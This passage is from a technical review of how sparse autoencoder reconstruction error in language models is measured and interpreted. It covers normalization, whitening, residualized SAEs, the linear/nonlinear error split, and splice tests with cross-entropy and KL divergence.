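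Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs on activations normalized token by token, and on activations from only "ordinary tokens", those with norms below a cutoff. They scored the results in the original space.

| Model | Training | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, ordinary tokens | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 13.7% | 13.6% | 4.114 |
| | Normalized per token | 13.8% | | 4.129 |
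| | Long tokens discarded | 7,687% | 13.4% | 5.320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 19.8% | 19.8% | 3.042 |
| | Normalized per token | 19.5% | | 3.038 |
| | Long tokens discarded | 2,427% | 19.5% | 3.769 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 32.3% | 27.8% | 2.505 |
| | Normalized per token | 47.4% | | 2.656 |
| | Long tokens discarded | 25,329% | 34.3% | 2.866 |

Normalizing activations to equal length made little difference in GPT-2 and Gemma and made the Qwen SAE clearly worse. PC1 also dominates Qwen's ordinary tokens, so normalization can't remove its dominance, though that doesn't explain why the error rose. Discarding the tokens with long activations hardly improved the reconstruction of the others, and in Qwen it made the reconstruction worse. An SAE trained without those tokens is useful only if the researcher leaves their activations unchanged when running the model.

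### One SAE for every layer

Scale matters most when a single loss covers several layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one TopK SAE on the residual stream of all layers of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. They used the FVU as the loss because plain squared error would have favored the layers with the largest activations. The raw squared error of the finished SAEs still rose with depth, since it isn't divided by the variance. The extra loss term that keeps unused directions alive also stayed on the raw scale, and they attribute dead directions and a higher FVU at the last layer of Pythia-70M to this. *FineScope* (2025), a method for selecting training text with SAEs, also uses an FVU-style loss so that errors are comparable across layers.

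On the first five layers of Pythia-70M, the shared SAE had an FVU of 6.9 to 13.7 percent, only slightly worse than the 6.7 to 13.6 percent for SAEs trained on each layer alone.

Lawson and colleagues also tried a tuned lens, a linear map fitted for each layer that translates its activations into the coordinates of the last layer. They computed the FVU on the translated vectors, then translated the reconstructions back to measure the model's loss. In Pythia-70M, the FVU fell from 9.7 to 3.0 percent and the increase in cross-entropy fell from 0.565 to 0.274, but the KL divergence did not improve. In Pythia-410M, the FVU fell from 8.1 to 7.3 percent, but the increase in cross-entropy doubled from 0.414 to 0.827.

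### Whitening

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so the FVU in whitened coordinates is the unweighted average of the components' FVUs. In GPT-2, PC1 would have a weight of 1/768, the same as the smallest component.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whiten the input using principal components estimated once, before training. The SAE encodes and decodes whitened vectors, and the L1 penalty applies to the whitened coefficients, but the training code undoes the whitening before it computes squared error. Any drop in variance explained is therefore measured on the original, unwhitened scale.

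They compared whitened and standard SAEs at a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 or 65,536 directions and 500 million training tokens. They used three penalty strengths for the ReLU SAEs and 80 or 160 active directions for the TopK SAEs. The scores are averages over all settings, on tests from SAEBench:

| | ReLU, standard | ReLU, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
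|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Single-feature probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one class and no others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Sarawatula and Klindt call the drop in reconstruction quality minor, about 5 percent of the variance explained. But unexplained variance grew by 22 percent for ReLU and 26 percent for TopK. The gap between the prediction-preservation score and a perfect score more than doubled for ReLU and roughly tripled for TopK. In return, probing accuracy rose by about 5.5 percentage points for both designs.

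The TopK comparison is more reliable because whitening doesn't change the number of active directions. For ReLU SAEs, a penalty of the same strength has a different effect on whitened coefficients, just as it does after division by a single number, and the averages don't show whether L0 stayed the same. The large gains on the last two tests appear only for ReLU, and the small changes for TopK are not statistically significant.

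Whitening changes which directions TopK selects, which may explain why probing improves while variance explained falls. Suppose a token's component is 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. In the original units, TopK with one active direction keeps the component of 10 and leaves a squared error of 9. In whitened units the components are 1 and 3, so TopK keeps the second and leaves a squared error of 100 in the original units. The whitened SAE reconstructs this token much less well, but it keeps the component that is more unusual for its direction. This example assumes that the dictionary directions have a fixed length in whitened coordinates.

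Sarawatula and Klindt support the method with a simulation that has two coordinates and two true directions. After whitening, but not before, the sparsest dictionaries were also the closest to the true directions. The simulation has no superposition because it has no more directions than coordinates, so it is only weak evidence about SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that whitening gives weight to directions that may be noise.

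In Delisle and Tan's tests, whitening helped on Qwen-2.5-7B but not on Gemma-2-2B, where it raised total FVU from 4.4 to 4.9 percent and left content FVU and cross-entropy almost unchanged. Before dividing, their version adds one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every component's variance. In Qwen, that amount is about 300 times the average variance of the other components, so whitening mostly shrinks PC1 relative to them. This probably explains why whitening and PC1 bypass gave nearly the same content FVU on Qwen.

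### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Much of a layer's activation is a copy of what was already in the residual stream. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this carry-over before training. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map with an offset from each to the next, using 500,000 tokens. The SAE for the later layer is trained only on the remainder,

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + b),$$

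after they have scaled it to a standard size. To get back to the original activation, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the reconstructed remainder. Errors at one layer therefore carry over into the next.

They compared these residualized SAEs with ordinary ones at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. All were BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 directions. Across four sparsity levels, from 40 to 320 active directions, the ordinary SAEs explained 82.3 to 90.2 percent of the variance and the residualized ones 78.0 to 86.4 percent. The residualized SAEs explained 69.6 to 83.2 percent of the variance in the remainder.

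The residualized SAEs gave the model a lower loss in most tests. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers and gave each SAE the unmodified activations, the residualized SAEs had lower cross-entropy at every sparsity level. With 320 active directions, their cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model. When each SAE instead received activations altered by the earlier replacements, the ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest active directions, but the residualized ones did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active directions and three spacings between layers, this sequential replacement raised cross-entropy by 0.743 to 1.093 with residualized SAEs and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary ones.

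The comparison favors the residualized SAEs in that they can use more active directions. Everything after layer 18 depends only on the residual stream leaving that layer, so if the replacement covers every token, the test with unmodified inputs measures only the reconstruction at layer 18. An ordinary SAE builds that reconstruction from its own active directions, while the residualized one also uses those active at layers 0, 6 and 12, up to four times as many in total. The extra directions could explain the better cross-entropy, but they make the lower variance explained more surprising.

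Other tests gave mixed results. At the lowest L0, probing with the five best features was 87.9 percent accurate with residualized SAEs and 84.9 percent accurate with ordinary ones. On Gemma, residualized SAEs raised single-feature probing accuracy from 78.6 to 84.0 percent. Ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a spurious cue from a classifier.

### Comparing variance explained across layers and models

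Variance explained may differ between two layers because of the SAEs, the activations, or the settings. The scale of the activations has no direct effect on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but a sparsity penalty that isn't adjusted for scale gives layers different L0s, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed.

A dominant direction has a much larger effect. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share of the variance falls from 94 percent at layer 3 to 11 percent at the last layer. Suppose SAEs at both layers reconstructed PC1 exactly and left 22 percent of the content variance unexplained. The chart would show 98.7 percent of the variance explained at layer 3 and 80.4 percent at the last layer. This drop would come entirely from the activations, since content FVU would be the same at both layers.

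Content carried over from earlier layers can make later layers look better understood than they are. If an earlier layer linearly predicts 80 percent of a layer's variance, an SAE that explains 95 percent of the total may have reconstructed the predictable part perfectly and missed a quarter of what is new. Scores at neighboring layers also aren't independent evidence, since the SAEs reconstruct much of the same content. But the carried-over content changes form somewhat between layers. In Lawson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-70M, the SAE trained on layer 3 left 47 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 4, compared with 14 percent for the SAE trained on layer 4.

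Even a real difference in FVU may not be a difference in how well the SAE preserves the model's behavior. These are the scores of the separate SAEs for Pythia-70M, each tested on its own layer with 32 active directions:

| Layer | FVU | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.182 |
| 1 | 10.1% | 0.254 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 0.542 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.499 |
| 4 | 13.6% | 0.369 |

Layers 1 and 2 have the same FVU, but the reconstruction at layer 2 does twice as much damage as the one at layer 1. Layer 4 has the highest FVU, but its reconstruction does less damage than those at layers 2 and 3.

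Comparisons between parts of a layer have the same problem. *Gemma Scope* found roughly similar FVUs for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more. The developers suggest this is because a sublayer's output is usually small compared with the stream. If the stream has length 100 and an MLP adds a vector of length 10, an error with 20 percent of the squared length has length about 45 in the stream and 4.5 in the MLP output.

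FVU is no better for comparing models. Among Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAEs for eight models, the one for Llama 3.2 3B had the highest average FVU, 29.9 percent, but the smallest increase in cross-entropy, 0.347. The one for GPT-2 small had an FVU of 9.3 percent and an increase of 0.759. The one for Gemma 2 2B had the largest increase, 1.483, with an FVU of 21.0 percent, even though it was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens instead of the usual one billion.

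## How much of the error can be predicted from the activation

Two SAEs with the same FVU can leave very different errors. Engels and colleagues split the error vector into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder that it can't. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error. This share shrank as dictionaries grew, while the size of the remainder hardly changed in middle layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned and dense signals that a sparse code can't represent. The regression can't separate missing features from dense signals, and it can also assign part of a missing feature to the remainder.

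### Three regressions

The 329 SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and kept the tokens after position 200, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and measured $R^2$ on the rest. The models have fewer than 5,000 coordinates, so overfitting was not a serious risk. With $x$ for the activation and $e$ for the error vector, the regressions are as follows (the offsets are left out):

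| Predicted quantity | Formula | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | $\lVert e\rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x$ | 70–95% |
| Error vector | $e \approx Bx$ | 15–72% |
| Squared length of a larger SAE's error on the same token | $\lVert e_{\text{large}}\rVert^2 \approx c\,\lVert e_{\text{small}}\rVert^2$ | High, but lower for SAEs further apart in size |

The length of the error was the easiest to predict. The paper's summary gives a range of 70 to 95 percent, but its results for the first few and last few layers are lower.

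A linear function can predict the squared length of the error $e$ exactly if $e$ is a sum of perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at a fixed strength. For example, if there are two directions with strengths 3 and 4, let $a$ be 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Then $a \cdot e$ equals the squared length of $e$, which is 0, 9, 16 or 25 depending on which directions are present. The same vector works on the whole activation if everything else in it is perpendicular to these two directions. The prediction is less exact when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is 0.90 (the paper's appendix gives 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic slip).

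Engels and colleagues therefore see the high $R^2$ as a sign that errors consist largely of sparse, nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned. A simpler possibility is that some kinds of text are harder to reconstruct than others, and an activation may linearly encode what kind of text it comes from. The activation would then predict the length of the error even if no feature were missing. Engels and colleagues tested some simple predictors, none of which represents the kind of text: the token's identity, the number of active directions, the activation's length and the model's loss. All of them did worse than the full activation, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

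The comparison between SAEs of different sizes used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 near 60. A single number $c$ scales the small SAE's error for every token, so a high $R^2$ means that the larger SAE reconstructs mostly the same tokens badly as the small one. Researchers could therefore use a small SAE to predict which tokens a larger one will reconstruct badly.

### Linear and nonlinear error

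The linear error is $Bx$, the part of the error vector that the best linear map predicts. The nonlinear error is $e - Bx$. A least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the two parts of the FVU add up:

$$\text{FVU} = \text{FVU}_{\text{linear}} + \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = (1 - R^2)\,\text{FVU}$$

This relation holds exactly on the fitting data if $R^2$ is pooled over all coordinates. Engels and colleagues average $R^2$ over coordinates instead, so it holds only approximately for their figures.

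Here are two imaginary SAEs with the same score:

| | FVU | $R^2$ of the error vector | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 20% | 70% | 14% | 6% |
| Second SAE | 20% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

If the linear part of the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary should improve the first SAE much more than the second. This difference can't be predicted from FVU.

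In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but fell when L0 rose. The linear map therefore predicts a smaller share of the error of wider SAEs. If the nonlinear part stays at 10 percent while the FVU falls from 25 to 15 percent, $R^2$ falls from 60 to 33 percent. On individual tokens too, the linear error shrank with width and the nonlinear error mostly did not. At the other layers examined, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has few SAEs there to compare.

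Engels and colleagues then extrapolated both trends for layer 20. They fitted the total FVU with a power law plus a constant, as Gao and colleagues had done, and the nonlinear part with a horizontal line. The fitted constant lies above the line, so if both trends continue past the largest SAE they measured, some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became.

### Shrinkage and the encoder

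Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but the linear map does more than undo this shrinkage. If that were all it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along the activation. Even that quarter need not come from shrinkage, because a reconstruction of the best possible length still leaves an error with a component along the activation.

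They also tried a better encoder, gradient pursuit. This search algorithm keeps the SAE's dictionary but chooses the active directions for each activation greedily, adjusting the coefficients as it goes. With the same number of active directions, it lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So most of the nonlinear error doesn't seem to come from the encoder choosing poor directions, although a greedy search doesn't always find the best combination.

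Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model helped more. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the whole error.

### Whether the two parts really differ

Engels and colleagues tested whether an SAE could learn more from the linear error or the nonlinear error by training a new SAE on each. The errors came from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 directions, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the one trained on the nonlinear error. A language model was also about 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting when directions learned from the linear error would be active than when those learned from the nonlinear error would be.

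These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one pair of SAEs. Even the linear error was hard to reconstruct sparsely, which would be surprising if it consisted mainly of ordinary features that the SAE had not yet learned. Across all 329 SAEs, the activation also predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error noticeably less well than that of the linear error.

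Using layer 20 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy loss this removed. Each part's effect was roughly proportional to its share of the error, though the linear error perhaps removed slightly more than expected.

This is good evidence for squared error as a proxy, since the mix of the two parts makes little difference to the damage. But equal sensitivity to the two parts doesn't mean equal sensitivity to all directions, as Delisle and Tan's test of flattening PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B showed. The test also compares parts of the same error, so it can't show whether SAE errors do more damage than random perturbations of the same length.

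### What the regression can miss

The split has a property that makes its results harder to interpret. Write $n$ for the nonlinear error. Since the reconstruction is the activation minus the error,

$$\hat{x} = x - e = (I - B)\,x - n .$$

The nonlinear error is therefore, apart from its sign, the part of the reconstruction that no linear map can predict from the activation. A low nonlinear error is not by itself a sign of quality, since an SAE that returns the mean for every token has none: its error is a linear function of the activation. The identity also explains why the SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error, and Engels and colleagues caution that this result may be misleading for this reason.

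The linear map that recovers the linear error takes the full activation as input, and with that input the identity matrix recovers everything without an SAE. Recovering the linear error would take little extra information if $B$ needed only a few directions. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel of this kind to SAEs, but they did not test it.

To justify their interpretation, they model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part. The error then comes from features the SAE lacks, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE introduces in the features it has. They tested this split using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations. They removed some dictionary directions, added random noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced mistakes. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98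 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced part had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

A harder version of the test failed. Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero, but it was largest when about half of the directions were missing. They attribute this to the random directions lacking the structure of real SAE directions.

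Crowding can produce the same result. Suppose an activation takes one of four values in a plane, one unit up, down, left or right, each equally often. The SAE has directions for three of these but lacks "down", so its error is one unit down on a quarter of tokens and zero otherwise. The best linear map predicts only two thirds of the error's variance, because the "up" tokens lie on the same axis but have no error. The remaining third counts as nonlinear even though the SAE is missing only one ordinary feature.

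The assumption that an SAE learns the most common features and misses the rest may also be wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In such a case, the SAE has learned hardly any of the true features, so its error doesn't correspond to a set of missing ones.

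### Missing features

SAEs do miss features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an SAE with 34 million directions that had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model it was trained on, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list them all.

Their own experiment partly replicates the split. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, to leave room in the dictionary for rarer medical features, and compared them with Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the linear error consists of missing features, training on a narrower subject should reduce it. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance, and a linear map predicted less of their error.

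The medical SAEs had a smaller total error than the Gemma Scope SAEs, but a higher nonlinear FVU. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Nonlinear FVU measures the nonlinear error as a fraction of the activations' variance, so by their own measure the nonlinear part grew. This doesn't necessarily make the medical SAEs worse, since the nonlinear error also reflects how far the reconstruction departs from a linear function of the activation.

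### Dense signals

A sparse code poorly reconstructs a signal that spreads over many directions on every token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes a simple model of this, in which an activation has one steady direction plus random variation spread evenly over many others. Suppose the variation covers 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each, so its average squared length is 100. If a dictionary direction needs a component above 3 to become active, each one is active on only about 0.1 percent of tokens, so nearly all of the variation ends up in the error. A linear map can predict this error almost perfectly by projecting the activation onto the 100 directions, even though the SAE isn't missing any sparse feature.

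Comparing SAEs of different widths may separate the two explanations. A wider SAE has room for more rare features, but the extra width doesn't help it reconstruct a dense signal if L0 stays the same. The linearly predictable error that remains in the extrapolation to very wide SAEs is therefore the best candidate for error from a dense signal.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides evidence that dense signals exist. It took the dense directions (those active on more than 10 percent of tokens) from the dictionary of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace they span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense directions than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer directions did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense directions. Some dense directions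 track position in the text or the current topic, which are present on every token. The experiment covers only signals that the SAE learned, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from dense signals that it didn't learn.

### Curved structure

Some concepts lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for days of the week, colors and temperatures. They trained five designs of SAE and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. These SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant directions, most of them active on only a stretch of it. A small, fixed group of directions that spans the space the curve lies in could represent it compactly.

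Curvature alone doesn't force an error. A circle lies in a plane, so four directions (up, down, left and right) reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at once. An error appears when the SAE covers the circle with separate directions and activates only the nearest one:

| Directions around the circle | Squared error | Share of the error that is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
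| 16 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By symmetry, the best linear map can only rescale the activation, so the share of the error it predicts equals the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained. An SAE that covers curves in this way therefore leaves almost purely nonlinear error, the opposite of what a dense signal leaves. The error in this example falls to about a quarter each time the number of directions doubles, whereas the measured nonlinear error stayed constant, so curved structure is a natural explanation for the nonlinear part but doesn't match how it scales.

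The two could be compatible if larger SAEs stop adding directions to curves. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how an SAE divides its directions between common curved features and rarer ones. If adding directions to a common curve keeps slowly reducing the loss, the SAE can use most of its dictionary on that curve. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features. In that case, the linear error would shrink slowly, because new directions would go to the curve instead of to missing features.

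But when Michaud and colleagues trained real SAEs on artificial curved surfaces where the strength of the feature also varied, the SAEs did not keep adding directions to cover the surface, and the loss soon stopped falling. That would fit a constant nonlinear error better, although their loss includes the sparsity penalty as well as the reconstruction error. They leave open which case applies to language models, because nobody knows how often the true features occur or what shape they have. Bhalla and colleagues did not split their SAEs' error into linear and nonlinear parts, which would directly test whether curved concepts account for the part that stays constant.

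## What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Splitting the error vector into parts shows what kind of error an SAE makes, but not how much the model depends on what is missing. The splice test measures that dependence more directly by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction and comparing the output with the unmodified model's.

In GPT-2 small, early SAE reconstructions changed the output about two to four times as much as random errors of the same length. Much of that gap arose because the random errors used for comparison were unrealistic. SAEs trained directly on the model's output disrupt that output much less for the same number of active directions, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

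### Cross-entropy increase and KL divergence

The two basic scores are the increase in cross-entropy and the KL divergence. Write $p_a$ for the original model's probability of token $a$, $q_a$ for the probability after the splice, and $t_a$ for how often $a$ really comes next in that context. Averaged over the text, the scores are

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \sum_a t_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a} .$$

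The increase in cross-entropy and the KL divergence differ only in their weights, so they would be equal if the model's probabilities matched the real frequencies exactly. Because KL divergence is never negative, a splice can lower cross-entropy only where the model's own probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and two wrong tokens 0.5 and 0.1, and splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The cross-entropy loss on this token doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs is 0.64 nats. Someone who thinks the model's preferences among wrong tokens are noise may prefer cross-entropy, but explaining the model, including its mistakes, requires the KL divergence.

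### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the cross-entropy increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{splice}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

$\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros (zero ablation). A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it increases the loss as much as zero ablation does.

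Zero ablation of the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, so the model can do little better than guess. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8. This makes the denominator large, so a bad reconstruction can still get a high score. The table assumes an original loss of 3 and compares a residual stream SAE, where zero ablation raises the loss by 8, with an SAE for a sublayer the model can almost do without, where it raises the loss by 0.5.

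| Increase in cross-entropy | Increase in perplexity | Loss recovered, residual stream | Loss recovered, sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 95% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 123% | 90% | −60% |

Real scores show the same compression. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a TopK SAE on each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The layer 3 SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.070 and recovered 98.9 percent of the loss. The layer 15 SAE raised it by 0.389, more than five times as much, and still recovered 94.5 percent. Loss recovered is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the original loss and the zero-ablation loss.

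Another approach is to estimate how much compute is needed to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. When Gao and colleagues spliced their SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. This measure requires a curve relating loss to compute for that kind of model, which outside researchers rarely have.

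All of these scores are averages over ordinary text. A large model might still predict most of the common continuations after losing much of what it computes for rare ones, so a good average score doesn't show that the reconstruction preserves rarely used abilities.

### SAE errors against random errors of the same length

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the length of the error vector explains the damage done by replacing activations with their reconstructions. He used public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and about two million tokens of text. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the activation. If only squared error mattered, the two replacements would do equal damage.

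Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions had an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological and suggested that lowering squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

He tested several simple explanations:

- Shrinkage: the gap remained when he corrected for the length of the reconstruction. This doesn't rule out shrinkage entirely, because an L1 penalty also changes the direction of the reconstruction.
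- Accumulation: errors on many tokens might reinforce each other. He replaced only the 32nd token of each text, and the SAE reconstruction still had more than twice the KL divergence of the random point.
- Outliers: a few terrible reconstructions might raise the average. The whole distribution of KL divergences was shifted, not just its tail. But on single tokens the results varied widely. Some reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, and many were far worse.

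The gap did not depend on how common a token was. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers.

The second-order formula for KL divergence suggests a less alarming explanation. A random vector spreads its squared length almost evenly over all directions, and the model is insensitive to most of them. Suppose that 50 of GPT-2's 768 directions have a sensitivity of 0.1 and the rest have a sensitivity of 0.001. A random error puts about 6.5 percent of its squared length in the 50 sensitive directions. An SAE error of the same length that puts 20 percent there causes 2.8 times as much KL divergence. This could happen because the SAE's errors lie mostly in the directions the activations use, which is where one would expect missing features to be.

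### More realistic random errors

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved an activation in an early layer of GPT-2 small in different directions and recorded the KL divergence as the distance grew. Evenly spread random directions had much less effect than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so they considered the evenly spread kind a poor baseline. Moving towards another real activation changed the output at a shorter distance than moving towards a random one.

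Their directions had a flaw of their own. Moving an activation $x$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards another activation $y$ gives

$$x + \alpha(y - x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,y ,$$

so the move also removes a share $\alpha$ of the original activation. The damage might come from that removal and not from anything special about $y$. Heimersheim later added a note that he had become less confident in this part of the results.

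Lee and Heimersheim (2024) fixed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* by using the difference between two unrelated activations, $y_1 - y_2$, which doesn't contain $x$. If activations are sums of feature directions, so is this difference, with some of the directions negated. Differences between real activations had nearly the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same covariance. Both changed the output more than evenly spread random directions did, but less than directions that subtract the original activation.

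Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test on about two million tokens, adding the new baselines, and confirmed his original gap against evenly spread noise. Their abstract reports that SAE errors are "no longer pathologically high" against the improved baseline, but the results are less clear-cut. The new baselines generally had an average KL divergence closer to that of the SAE reconstruction, though how close varied considerably by layer. At layer 6, the SAEs and the covariance-matched baseline had nearly the same KL divergence across a range of L0 values. Overall, the gap shrank a great deal and disappeared at some layers but remained at others.

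The new baseline may be slightly unfair to SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim chose it because SAE errors don't necessarily subtract the original activation, but an SAE that omits features does subtract part of it. If the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the activation and the length that minimizes squared error, the vector from the activation to the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of −0.44 with the activation. A fair baseline would remove some of the original activation, and it would probably do more damage than $y_1 - y_2$.

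At some layers, an SAE error does about as much damage as moving the same distance along the difference between two unrelated activations. SAE training therefore doesn't seem to steer the error away from the directions the model uses, as one would expect from training on squared error. Engels and colleagues similarly found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error did damage roughly in proportion to their size.

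These comparisons all use GPT-2 small, and Gurnee's SAEs were early ones trained with an L1 penalty. Lee and Heimersheim got similar results with the ordinary SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained, but these also use an L1 penalty. Repeating the test on TopK or JumpReLU SAEs for larger models would show whether the result depends on shrinkage or on GPT-2. A different test suggests that SAE directions don't capture everything the model responds to. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, artificial activations built from SAE directions with realistic statistics lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where small changes barely affect the output.

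### SAEs trained on the model's output

If squared error doesn't measure what the model uses, one remedy is to train the SAE on the splice test itself. Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small. The ordinary kind minimizes squared error at its own layer. The end-to-end kind instead minimizes the KL divergence between the spliced and original predictions. The third kind minimizes that KL divergence plus the squared error between the spliced and original activations at all later layers. All three have an L1 penalty, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

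At the same L0, both new kinds raised cross-entropy less than 45 percent as much as ordinary SAEs. To compare the SAEs more closely, Braun and colleagues chose one of each kind with a similar loss increase at layer 6:

| SAE | L0 | Directions in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

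The ordinary SAE needs two and a half times as many active directions as the end-to-end one. A larger dictionary or twice as much training text did not noticeably close the gap. Ordinary SAEs therefore use much of their capacity for variance that matters little for the output. Their directions also lie closer together, which suggests that they split some features into several near-copies.

With the end-to-end SAE, the model reaches a similar prediction despite much larger reconstruction errors. The squared error is higher at layer 6, as expected, but also at every later layer, so the model gets there through different intermediate activations. Braun and colleagues worry that such an SAE could learn a direction that exploits a later-layer transformation the model normally uses for something else, or not at all. In that case, an analyst reading the dictionary would be studying a computation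 the original model doesn't perform.

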